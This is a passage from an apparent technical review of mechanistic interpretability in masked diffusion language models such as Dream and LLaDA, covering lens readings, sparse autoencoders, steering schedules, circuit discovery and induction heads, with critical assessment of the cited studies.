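| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

Part of the rise from left to right is trivial, because the model has filled in more positions by then and can copy their words. But agreement at the last layer also rose from 3.6 to 53.1 percent among positions still masked, so that layer already predicts many of the final words before the model writes them.

In the two large models, agreement appeared abruptly, at about layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. Zhou and colleagues describe this as a difference between small and large models, but they also changed the lens, using a conditioned one for the small models and a plain one for the large models.

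Agreement can also rise suddenly without a sudden change in the state, because it depends only on which token scores highest. If the right word's score rises by 1 at each layer while a competing token stays at 25.5, agreement is zero up to layer 25 and complete from layer 26. The mask token is a likely competitor, since a masked position starts out as that token's embedding.

Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, read LLaDA's layers on ten school-level maths problems, applying the final normalisation and suppressing the mask token's score. Early layers still predicted few of the final words, and late layers predicted many more. But Zhong and colleagues describe the change across layers as smooth, partly because neighbouring layers' states had an average cosine similarity of 0.93.

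That similarity is weak evidence in LLaDA. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found that one entry of its residual stream stays extremely large at every position through the first half of the layers. If a state has one entry of 30 and a hundred entries of size 1, its squared length is 900 + 100 = 1,000, and two such states that share only the large entry have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. When Conzelmann and colleagues left out the large entry, LLaDA's layers looked less alike, though still more alike than those of an ordinary Llama model.

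Zhong and colleagues have better evidence from skipping layers. Skipping a single layer lowered accuracy from 70 to 61 percent on average, and skipping layers 15 to 18 lowered it to 30 percent. They tested only ten problems, but the size of the second drop suggests that LLaDA needs its middle layers even though the lens finds few of the final words there. This fits a general limit of the lens described in *PatchLens* (2026), which is that later layers may rely on information that never appears as a top-ranked token. The abrupt rise probably marks where LLaDA converts its state into words rather than where it works out what to write.

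### Separate dictionaries for masked and visible positions

SAEs can describe these middle layers even if their states don't decode into words. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on Dream and LLaDA, and on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B for comparison. Each SAE has about 16,000 features and covers one of six layers, with one of six limits on how many features can be active at once.

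To train an SAE on a diffusion model, a researcher has to choose which positions to use. A visible position holds a known word, while a masked one holds only what the model has inferred from the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues masked a random share of each text, ran the model once, and trained one SAE on the masked positions and another on the visible ones. Varying the share exposed each SAE to activations from both lightly and heavily masked texts. This matters because activations change with the share of masks, much as they change with the noise level in image generators. But random masks differ from those in real generation, where the model usually fills in the easy words first and leaves the hard ones masked.

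A language model labeled each feature by describing what the most strongly activating passages had in common. In a second query, it used only this description to guess which new passages would activate the feature. It got 13 of 14 guesses right for a feature about the Internet of Things, but only 4 of 14 for one that supposedly responds to the letter "e". These are selected examples, so they show that clear features exist but not how common they are.

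The SAEs rebuilt activations better when more features could be active, and deep layers needed more features than early ones. Wang and colleagues call their measure explained variance:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the average squared length of the activation, whereas a true variance would first subtract the mean. In the earlier example, an SAE that rebuilt only the large entry would score 0.9. Good scores in LLaDA's early layers may therefore be weak evidence that the features capture the text.

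### Why would an imperfect copy lower the loss?

A second test puts the SAE into the model. Wang and colleagues replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss on masked words changed:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(h \leftarrow \hat h) - \mathcal{L}(h)$$

In ordinary language models, the reconstruction loses information, which raises the model's loss. In early layers of Dream and LLaDA, however, the loss fell when few features were active. This reduction shrank towards zero as more features became active and the reconstruction became more accurate. Qwen and Llama showed a much weaker effect or none. Wang and colleagues don't explain why the less accurate reconstructions lowered the loss.

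LLaDA's early layers may simply be robust to damage. Conzelmann and colleagues found that they are highly redundant apart from the one large entry. Setting that entry to zero reduced accuracy on maths problems from 83 percent to 0, but other kinds of simplification had much less effect. Storing LLaDA's weights at only 3 bits each reduced accuracy on the same test by 1.8 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Llama. An SAE that keeps the large entry and simplifies the rest may therefore do little harm.

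But tolerance can't explain why the loss falls, only why it doesn't rise. It also can't explain the result for Dream, whose layers resemble those of Qwen, the model it started from, rather than LLaDA's. Qwen shows little or no drop in loss, so Dream's drop probably comes from its diffusion training or from testing it on masked text.

Another possibility is that the SAE makes an overconfident model more cautious. Suppose the model chooses between two words. In eight of ten cases it gives the right word a probability of 0.99, and in the other two only 0.01. Its average loss is 0.93. If the SAE changes the state so that these probabilities become 0.8 and 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64, even though the model picks the same word in every case. Nobody appears to have tested this on Dream or LLaDA, but it would be easy to check whether the SAE also makes the models choose the right word more often.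 If it does, the SAE may be removing something that interferes with the prediction.

A faithful SAE should reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, so the ideal change in loss is zero, and a lower loss does not make the SAE better, whatever the cause. The loss can also stay the same when the predictions change, because improvements on some words can cancel damage on others. A safer measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE, which is zero only if they are identical. In the two-word example, the divergence is 0.16 even though the loss improves.

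### Fine-tuned models and the order of filling in

The same caution applies to reusing SAEs on fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues inserted SAEs trained on Dream's base version into its instruction-tuned version, and compared them with SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version itself. The two sets changed the loss almost equally at five of the six layers. At the last one, layer 27, the base SAEs did worse, especially on the model's own answers to instructions. Researchers can probably skip retraining SAEs for most layers. But Wang and colleagues also describe the features as stable, and equal changes in loss do not show that any given feature keeps its meaning.

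Wang and colleagues also used the features to compare three orders in which Dream can fill in words. On 800 maths problems, filling in one word per step, Dream got 8 percent right when it chose positions at random, 56 percent when it chose the position where the top word had the largest lead over the second, and 59 percent when it chose the position with the least uncertain prediction.

To see how the model's state develops under each order, they compared the sets of strongest features, $A$ and $B$, at the same position in consecutive steps:

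$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two sets of four features share three, their similarity is 3/5. Under the random order, the features changed little from step to step. Under the two better orders, features at masked positions changed more at first and then settled, while features in deep layers kept changing after the model had filled in the word.

These later changes must come from new words elsewhere in the text, because the input at a filled-in position stays the same. Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help design better orders. But with only three orders, it is hard to tell whether the patterns contribute to good answers or merely accompany coherent text. Comparing right and wrong answers under the same order would be more informative.

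### Steering at every step

To steer a diffusion model, a researcher must choose at which positions and steps to intervene. Wang and colleagues added a feature's direction at every one of 30 denoising steps, at all positions in Dream and only at masked positions in LLaDA. Their overall score is the concept gain (the increase in how strongly the text expresses the feature's concept) plus 0.3 times the relative reduction in perplexity (a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model). Each cell below gives the concept gain, then the overall score.

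| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE for masked positions | Dream, SAE for visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.11 | 0.13 / 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.13 / 0.11 | 0.17 / 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18 / 0.08 | 0.17 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 0.22 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.28 / 0.15 | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.26 / 0.16 |
| 27 | 0.03 / −0.02 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.33 / 0.38 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that steering often works better in diffusion models, typically by a factor of two to ten in deep layers. For Dream, this is clear only at layer 27, where steering barely affects Qwen. At the first four layers listed in the table, Dream's concept gain exceeds Qwen's only at layer 10, by 0.01. Dream's advantages in overall score at those layers come mainly from smaller increases in perplexity.

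Dream also receives more steering. It recomputes every position at each of the 30 steps, so the same position can receive the push 30 times, whereas Qwen computes each position once. But more steps do not always strengthen the effect. In one example, a feature for upper and lower limits produced repetitive text about limits with 10 steps, but only a brief mention with 50.

### Choosing when to intervene

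Zhou and colleagues argue that steering at every step wastes effort and damages the text, because different properties of a text form at different times. They trained SAEs on all four models and looked for features that distinguish positive from negative reviews, sports from business news, and formal from informal writing. During generation, they divided the steps into eight blocks and measured what share $f_b$ of the features' total growth fell into block $b$. The steering strength in each block is proportional to that share:

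$$w_b = \frac{f_b}{\max_{b'} f_{b'}}$$

If there were only four blocks, with growth of 6, 3, 1 and 0, the weights would be 1, 0.5, 0.17 and 0. In MDLM's deepest SAE layer, topic features reached half of their growth after 2 percent of the steps, and sentiment features after 23 percent.

A simple model shows why concentrating the effort could help. Let $s_k$ be how strongly the finished text responds to a push at step $k$, and suppose that the damage grows with the square of the push and is equally severe at every step. The best schedule then pushes in proportion to $s_k$. Compared with equal pushes at all $n$ steps that cause the same total damage, it increases the effect by a factor of

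$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{n\sum_k s_k^2}{\big(\sum_k s_k\big)^2}}$$

For responses of 6, 3, 1 and 0, this is $\sqrt{4 \times 46 / 100} \approx 1.36$, a gain of 36 percent. If all steps respond equally, there is no gain. But Zhou and colleagues cannot observe $s_k$ directly, so they assume that a text responds most when the features are growing. They justify this assumption mainly by the results.

They compared their adaptive schedule with uniform steering and with a window, which steers at full strength during the main period of growth and not at all outside it. The table shows averages over the three properties. Each cell gives a classifier's confidence that the text has the intended property, followed by a language model's fluency rating from 1 to 5.

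| Model | No steering | Uniform | Window | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34.2% / 2.32 | 89.5% / 2.06 | 89.6% / 2.07 | 89.1% / 2.15 |
| SEDD | 33.4% / 2.23 | 97.7% / 2.00 | 96.5% / 2.10 | 89.1% / 2.17 |
| LLaDA | 35.1% / 3.56 | 95.0% / 2.56 | 91.6% / 2.64 | 84.8% / 2.97 |
| Dream | 30.8% / 3.75 | 99.5% / 2.05 | 99.2% / 2.08 | 98.8% / 2.21 |

Adaptive steering keeps text more fluent than uniform steering does in all four models, but it gives somewhat less control on SEDD and LLaDA. At equal confidence, it produced better text in 82 percent of comparisons. At equal quality, it achieved higher confidence in only 47 percent, which makes its advantage less clear. Zhou and colleagues also report that it did at least as well in 97.5 percent of comparisons at the same strength setting. This is weak evidence about the effect of timing, because adaptive steering applies less total steering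 at the same setting. Applying the same weights in a shuffled order would be a better test.

The simple model predicts that properties with more concentrated growth should benefit more. The three properties followed this order in MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA only because Zhou and colleagues judged the first two models by perplexity and LLaDA by fluency. They used fluency for LLaDA because, when heavily steered, it produces repetitive text with misleadingly low perplexity. When all three models are judged by fluency, only LLaDA follows the predicted order.

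SAEs were not always the best tool. On Dream, adding the average difference between the two kinds of text, without an SAE, gave 95.5 percent confidence and a fluency of 2.96. On LLaDA, the same method reached only 52.8 percent confidence.

Dream's timing looks suspicious. All growth in its features fell into the last two of the eight blocks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to its origin in a left-to-right model. The sampler could also be the cause. They ran Dream for 256 steps to write 64 tokens. Under the standard rule with equal steps, the number of tokens to fill in after $k$ steps is

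$$\frac{64}{256 - k}$$

which stays below 1 for the first 192 steps. A sampler that rounds down would write nothing during that time, so the text and the features would stay the same for exactly six of the eight blocks. Counting the words at each step would show whether this happened. It might also help explain why adaptive steering was clearly better in only three of Dream's seven test conditions, compared with 19 of 21 for the other models, since uniform steering would lose nothing by pushing at steps that write no words.

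### Through the text or through the activations?

A push that writes no words leaves no trace because standard samplers discard the hidden states after each step, as Zhong and colleagues point out. If $x_k$ is the partly masked text at step $k$ and $\delta_k$ the push, then

$$x_{k+1} = G(x_k, \delta_k)$$

Within a step, steering changes activations at the steered position and, through attention, at other positions. It can affect later steps only through the words it has changed. For example, if steering towards sports makes the model write "match" at step 5, the model may fill in "players" nearby at step 6 even if steering has stopped, because "match" is now in its input. When steering continues at every step, each new word depends on both the current steering and the words that earlier steering produced.

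Neither steering study separates these two routes. Wang and colleagues steered all positions in one model and only masked positions in the other, so they can't compare the two choices directly. Both choices also change the text that later steps read.

Zhou and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect effects by position. They call an effect direct if a push changes the word at its own position, and indirect if it changes a word elsewhere through attention. They assume that the direct effect dominates because the relevant features are often more active at masked positions, but acknowledge that this does not prove it. Even if they are right, the words that a push changes directly can still influence all later steps.

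Their window experiments come closer to a test. For topic on MDLM, the window closes early, when most positions are still masked, yet the classifier gave the finished texts a probability close to 1 of being about sports. Any effect of steering on later words must have passed through the words already written. But a few words written during the window might be enough to produce that score, so the result doesn't show how much the later words changed.

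A researcher could measure the routes separately with two more runs. In the first, the researcher stops steering after a given step, so any difference in the words written afterwards comes from the text already written. In the second, the researcher keeps steering but fixes the text to match an unsteered run, so any change in the model's predictions comes from activations at the current step.

The first run would no longer isolate the effect of the text in a model that carries hidden states forward, because an intervention could persist from step to step without changing any words. Zhong and colleagues built such a version of LLaDA, in which the first layer can attend to the last layer's states from the previous step. After fine-tuning, it solved 83.5 percent of GSM8K problems, compared with 78.6 percent for the original.

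## Which circuits have been found in text diffusion models, and how?

Lens readings and SAE features can show what a text diffusion model represents at some layer and step, but not which heads and MLPs produce that representation. Work on that question is recent. *Dream Diary* (Tseng, Thasin and colleagues) examined how Dream does arithmetic but left causal tests to future work. Other researchers have since used gradients to rank the connections inside large models, or trained small models and worked out what each head does.

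### Comparing a diffusion model with the model it came from

*Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two diffusion models with the autoregressive models whose weights they started from (Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA-7B with LLaMA-2-7B). The heads and layers match within each pair, so every edge in one model has a counterpart in the other. Kong and colleagues scored each model's edges with EAP-IG, the version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients, and kept the 1,000 highest-scoring ones.

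| Task | Example | Denoising steps | Solved by both models: Qwen and Dream / LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | John and Mary go to the store, and John gives a toy to *Mary* | 1 | 86% / 85% |
| Greater-than | A film comes out in 1975 and becomes popular in *1976* | 2 | 88% / 79% |
| Countdown | Make 24 from 4, 6 and 8: *6 \* (8 − 4)* | 12 or 13 | 20% / 20% |
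| Infilling | The chef chopped the *fresh vegetables* and added them to the soup | 3 or 4 | 51% / 51% |

In the first two tasks, the words before the answer determine it, while in Countdown and infilling each word also has to fit what comes after it. For each pair of models and each task, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both models solved. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out many interesting cases. Dream solved 48 percent of all Countdown problems and Qwen only 24 percent, so the study excludes more than half of the problems Dream solved because Qwen failed them.

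### Corrupting a text that already contains masks

Kong and colleagues corrupt the input of a masked diffusion model by changing only visible words, keeping the masks, the target positions and the denoising schedule the same. Masking the word that carries the fact would give the clean and corrupted inputs different numbers of masks. The researchers change who gives the toy, alter a year from 1352 to 1301, or replace the word that constrains the missing phrase. In Countdown, they raise the target number by one and shuffle the other numbers, keeping only solvable puzzles whose answers have the same length. The ordinary model gets the same change in a prompt without masks.

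Gradients can't pass from one denoising step to the next, so each step gets its own scores. If $a_t(e)$ is the score of edge $e$ at step $t$, the combined score is the average over all $T$ steps:

$$\bar a(e) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(e)$$

Matching the two inputs is harder in the later steps of Countdown, when part of the answer is visible. If only the puzzle differs between them, as Kong and colleagues state, the corrupted input combines a new target with part of the old solution, which would rarely happen in normal use.

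### Fewer shared edges and earlier layers

To compare the two sets of 1,000 edges, Kong and colleagues divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges in either set. They also computed a centre of attribution, the average layer weighted by each layer's total score $A_\ell$:

$$\text{centre} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,A_\ell}{\sum_\ell A_\ell}$$

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Centre, Qwen → Dream | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Centre, LLaMA → DiffuLLaMA |
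|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.008 means Qwen and Dream share about 16 of their 1,000 edges on Countdown. On indirect object identification they share about 320, and the centre moves slightly later instead of earlier. Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps the inherited computation on tasks where reading from left to right is enough, and reorganises it on tasks where the whole output has to fit together.

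The depth results support this conclusion better than the overlaps do. Dream shares more edges with Qwen on infilling than on indirect object identification, and DiffuLLaMA shares few with LLaMA on any task. The shift towards earlier layers appears in both model pairs on Countdown and infilling, and it persists when Kong and colleagues resample the prompts or keep as few as 50 edges. But the greater-than task also shows a shift of four to six layers, so the tasks don't divide neatly into two groups.

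The size of the shift on infilling is uncertain. Dream's centre is 3.8 in the main results, which use three denoising steps. In a separate test that varied the number of steps, it is 10.6 with two steps and 10.7 with four, compared with 13.7 for Qwen. Kong and colleagues don't explain why Dream's centre is so much lower in the main results.

The overlap reported for Countdown also conflicts with the paper's lists of the top 30 edges in each model. Qwen's and Dream's lists share 12 edges for Countdown but only three for indirect object identification. If the Countdown lists are correct, the two models' top 50 edges must overlap by at least 12/88, or 0.14. But the highest overlap the paper reports for any number of edges between 50 and 1,000 is 0.041.

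The same lists show that Dream's centre, at layer 4.8, falls between two groups of edges. All of its 30 leading edges on Countdown are in the first two layers or the last seven. Dream seems to rely much more than Qwen on its earliest layers while still using its last ones.

### Do the retained edges matter?

On indirect object identification, Kong and colleagues found that removing the edges both models share cut accuracy to 28.1 percent, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared edges left it at 92.4 percent. The shared edges clearly matter, but they may also have higher scores than the unshared ones. Removing unshared edges with similar scores would show whether being shared makes any difference.

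For Countdown, Kong and colleagues set the outputs of selected components in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model to zero, and accuracy fell from 91.2 to 35.2 percent. When they did the same to random or later components, accuracy was 89.4 percent. The selected early components are therefore important in the diffusion model. Kong and colleagues report no matching test on the ordinary model, so we can't tell whether these components became more important during diffusion training.

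They also warn that 1,000 edges are not a complete circuit. Qwen2.5-7B has about 936,000 edges by the same count that gives 32,491 for GPT-2 small, so they kept roughly one in 900. They didn't test whether these edges can reproduce the behaviour when all the other edges carry corrupted values.

Low overlap is weak evidence of a new mechanism, because repeated searches of the same model can return different circuits that work equally well. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that circuits from EAP-IG and related methods vary greatly with small changes in the data or settings. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that different prompt templates activate distinct circuits. Kong and colleagues describe only one template per task. When they used a harder corruption for indirect object identification,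 the overlap was 0.390, higher than in either pair's main result, but the centre still did not move to an earlier layer.

A transfer test would be more informative. Qwen and Dream have the same structure, so a researcher could run Dream with only Qwen's 1,000 edges intact, then with only Dream's own 1,000, and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that such tests can detect real differences by training small transformers to follow two rules that used different groups of components. Their tests showed that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

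### What an average over steps can hide

An edge that scores 12 at one step and 0 at the other eleven has the same average as an edge that scores 1 at every step. If the scores keep their signs, an edge that helps early and hurts later can average to zero. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) makes a similar objection to averaging over examples. Averaging assumes that the model performs the same computation on every example, and the search can return only one circuit even if there are several.

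Kong and colleagues extracted circuits at single steps and report that more than 70 percent of the selected components were the same between steps, while the edges varied more. But an attention head can stay in the circuit and still attend to different positions at different steps. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models*, found that the positions receiving the most attention move during denoising. In one example, the first layer's attention shifted from around position 17 to position 34 after step 14, and reached position 46 after step 26.

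Denoising steps may also differ in how much computation they need. *Not All Denoising Steps Are Equal* (2026) gave small and large masked diffusion models the same partly masked texts and found that their predictions differed most at intermediate steps. If the large model's additional layers matter most at those steps, averaging over all steps would make their contribution look smaller.

The best causal evidence comes from attempts to change what a model has learned. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, inserted new facts into LLaDA by changing MLP weights, and fitted each change to an input in which the whole answer was masked. Among four-token answers that the edited model predicted correctly from that input, revealing the correct first token made at least one of the remaining predictions wrong in 53 percent of cases. In full generation, the edits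 worked for 92 percent of one-token answers but only 27 percent of four-token answers. Fitting the edits to partly revealed answers as well raised the four-token figure to 73 percent. These results show that an intervention that works at the first step can fail at the next, although they concern inserted facts rather than circuits that the model learned by itself.

For Countdown, separate results for each step could also test Kong and colleagues' explanation. At the first step, the answer is all masks, so Dream has no later words to use. If its early layers matter because they combine earlier and later words, their scores should rise as the answer fills in. If the scores are already high at the first step, Dream may instead be processing the puzzle differently. Kong and colleagues draw the circuits for individual steps but report the centre only for the average.

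### Induction from both sides

Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, studied a much simpler behaviour in models small enough to reverse-engineer. They trained ordinary and diffusion models on the same web text, with one to three attention layers and no MLPs. They then tested the models on sequences of 256 random tokens repeated once, with some tokens masked in one of the copies. If one copy contains W X A Y R and the other W X ? Y R, the model should copy A into the gap. The score is the increase in the correct token's log probability over a text with no repetition.

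One-layer models failed. A two-layer diffusion model scored 4.13 when the complete copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. A score of 4.13 means that repetition typically makes the correct token about 60 times more likely.

An ordinary model's induction head searches from a visible token, but a diffusion model has to start from a mask, and every mask has the same embedding. Its first layer therefore has to supply the information needed for the search:

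1. A previous-token head copies X to the gap and also to the position of A in the other copy.
2. A next-token head copies Y to the same two positions.
3. Induction heads in the second layer match the copied neighbours, attend from the gap to A, and raise A's score.

Catruna and Radoi checked this account on six diffusion models, with the normalisation layers removed so that they could separate each head's contribution exactly. The two-layer models scored 3.5 to 3.9. Removing the previous-token head lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.5, and removing the next-token head lowered it by 1.6 to 2.1. Removing any other first-layer head had a much smaller effect.

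They then looked at the weights. The score that determines how strongly a head attends from the gap to A is a product of a query vector $q$ and a key vector $k$, and each is a sum of contributions from earlier components:

$$q^{\top}k = \sum_i \sum_j q_i^{\top} k_j$$

For each induction head, the largest term was the one in which the same neighbour head supplied both sides. These terms ranged from 2.7 to 8.3, and all others were below 2.4. Each induction head's remaining weights copy the token it attends to. In one examined head, only about one in five tokens in the vocabulary received the highest score when copied, so copying probably relies on several heads.

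To test whether the two neighbour heads work independently, Catruna and Radoi wrote prompts in which the left neighbour pointed to A and the right neighbour to B. The models gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards B, and removing the next-token head shifted it towards A. This is strong evidence for the two routes, because the proposed circuit predicts the direction of each change. They did not test whether these heads are sufficient when everything else is removed.

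The diffusion model is much better at induction when it sees both sides of the gap, but it is no better than an ordinary model at using one side. With only the four tokens to the left of the gap visible nearby, the two-layer diffusion model scored 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the ordinary model. With four visible on each side, it scored 4.39. In indirect object identification, the answer is the last word, so a diffusion model should not have the advantage of seeing both sides. This is consistent with Kong and colleagues' finding of no shift to earlier layers on this task, but doesn't explain it.

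### The share of masks as a clock

LLaDA, Dream and Catruna and Radoi's models do not receive the step number, but they could estimate their progress from the share of masks. An attention head that gives equal weight to all $n$ positions and reads a 1 from each mask and a 0 from everything else would output exactly this share:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\,j \text{ is masked}\,] = \frac{\text{number of masks}}{n}$$

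Nobody has shown that the models use such a head, but Catruna and Radoi found that information about the share of masked tokens appears after the first attention layer. A linear probe on a single position could not predict this share from the input embeddings. After the first attention layer, the probe explained 82 to 91 percent of the variation in the share.

To find out whether this signal affects predictions, they kept the words around a gap fixed and masked more words far away. The prediction became less certain, and its entropy rose by 0.29 to 0.45. Then, in a lightly masked run, they replaced the part of the state that encodes the share of masks with its value from a heavily masked run, only at the gap. This reproduced between 13 and 88 percent of the rise, about 40 percent on average, while a random change of the same size had little effect. Later layers can still read the true share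 of masks from other positions, so one would not expect this replacement to reproduce the whole rise.

In *Subliminal Clocks*, Rulli, Fontanari and colleagues (2026) found a similar signal in Dream and in LLaDA-1.5, a later version of LLaDA. Their probes could estimate the share of filled-in positions from the state at a single position, whether it held a mask or a word. They then averaged the states across all positions of the answer for each stage of denoising. In a late layer, replacing the current stage's average with that of a later stage made the model more confident, while an earlier stage's average made it less confident. Random changes of the same size had no consistent effect on confidence. After a change at layer 6, later layers mostly restored the original signal.

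The steering result has another possible explanation, because the averages combine masked and filled-in positions. If $\tau$ is the share already filled in, then

$$\mu_\tau = (1-\tau)\,\mu_{\text{masked}} + \tau\,\mu_{\text{filled}}$$

Even if no single state encoded the time, moving from $\tau = 0.2$ to $0.8$ would add $0.6\,(\mu_{\text{filled}} - \mu_{\text{masked}})$ to every position. The model might become more confident because masked positions now resemble filled-in ones. Computing the averages from masked positions alone would rule this out. Catruna and Radoi's patch avoids the problem by comparing the same masked position in both runs. Their causal evidence is therefore stronger, though it comes from much smaller models.

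### How LLaDA looks up a fact

In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced factual recall in LLaDA by masking the subject of a sentence and then restoring the original activations in parts of the network at the subject's position. Restoring the first attention layer recovered 24 percent of the lost probability of the right answer, restoring MLPs 1 to 8 recovered 78 percent, and restoring both recovered 94 percent. The first attention layer kept 84 percent of its effect when the subject could attend only to the words that express the relation, such as "plays for". They conclude that this layer brings the relation into the subject's state, and the early MLPs then look up the fact.

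The same pattern appeared in Dream, and also when the object was visible and the subject hidden. This suggested a way to edit facts in both directions. Fitting each edit to several partly masked versions of a statement raised the share of correct answers to reversed questions from 22 to 63 percent on LLaDA and from 20 to 84 percent on Dream.

However, masking the subject also raises the share of masked tokens, which may itself make the model's predictions less certain. If the subject takes up three tokens of a ten-token sentence, the share rises by 30 percentage points. Park and Jo avoided this by adding noise to the subject's embeddings instead. They also found that early to middle MLPs at the subject matter most, so this location does not depend on masking the subject. They found the same location in the paired ordinary models, although the effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion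 models. Repeating Guo and colleagues' attention experiment with noise would show whether their finding about the first layer also holds without masking.

### Ranking edges or taking a model apart

Kong and colleagues' method works on 7-billion-parameter models and on tasks with several steps, but an edge score doesn't show what information the edge carries. To interpret the leading components, they used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to them directly. Heads in Qwen and LLaMA aligned strongly with particular names, while Dream's components aligned more weakly and with a broader range of tokens. Some of this difference may come from the logit lens itself, which often fails on early layers.

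Catruna and Radoi explain what each main head reads and writes, and they correctly predicted how their models would behave on conflicting prompts. But they studied one synthetic task in models without MLPs, so Dream may not copy words in the same way. Guo and colleagues' work is in between, since they identified what the first attention layer moves in an 8-billion-parameter model but didn't explain individual heads.

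The small circuit suggests a test on Dream. Qwen, from which Dream was initialised, may contain previous-token heads that Dream could reuse, but Qwen's causal mask rules out next-token heads. A researcher could give Dream repeated random tokens, find the heads that attend from a masked token to the token before or after it, and remove them one at a time. If removing a next-token head damages copying, Dream must have acquired that part of the circuit during diffusion training. The researcher could then examine the same head in Qwen to see what it did before that training.
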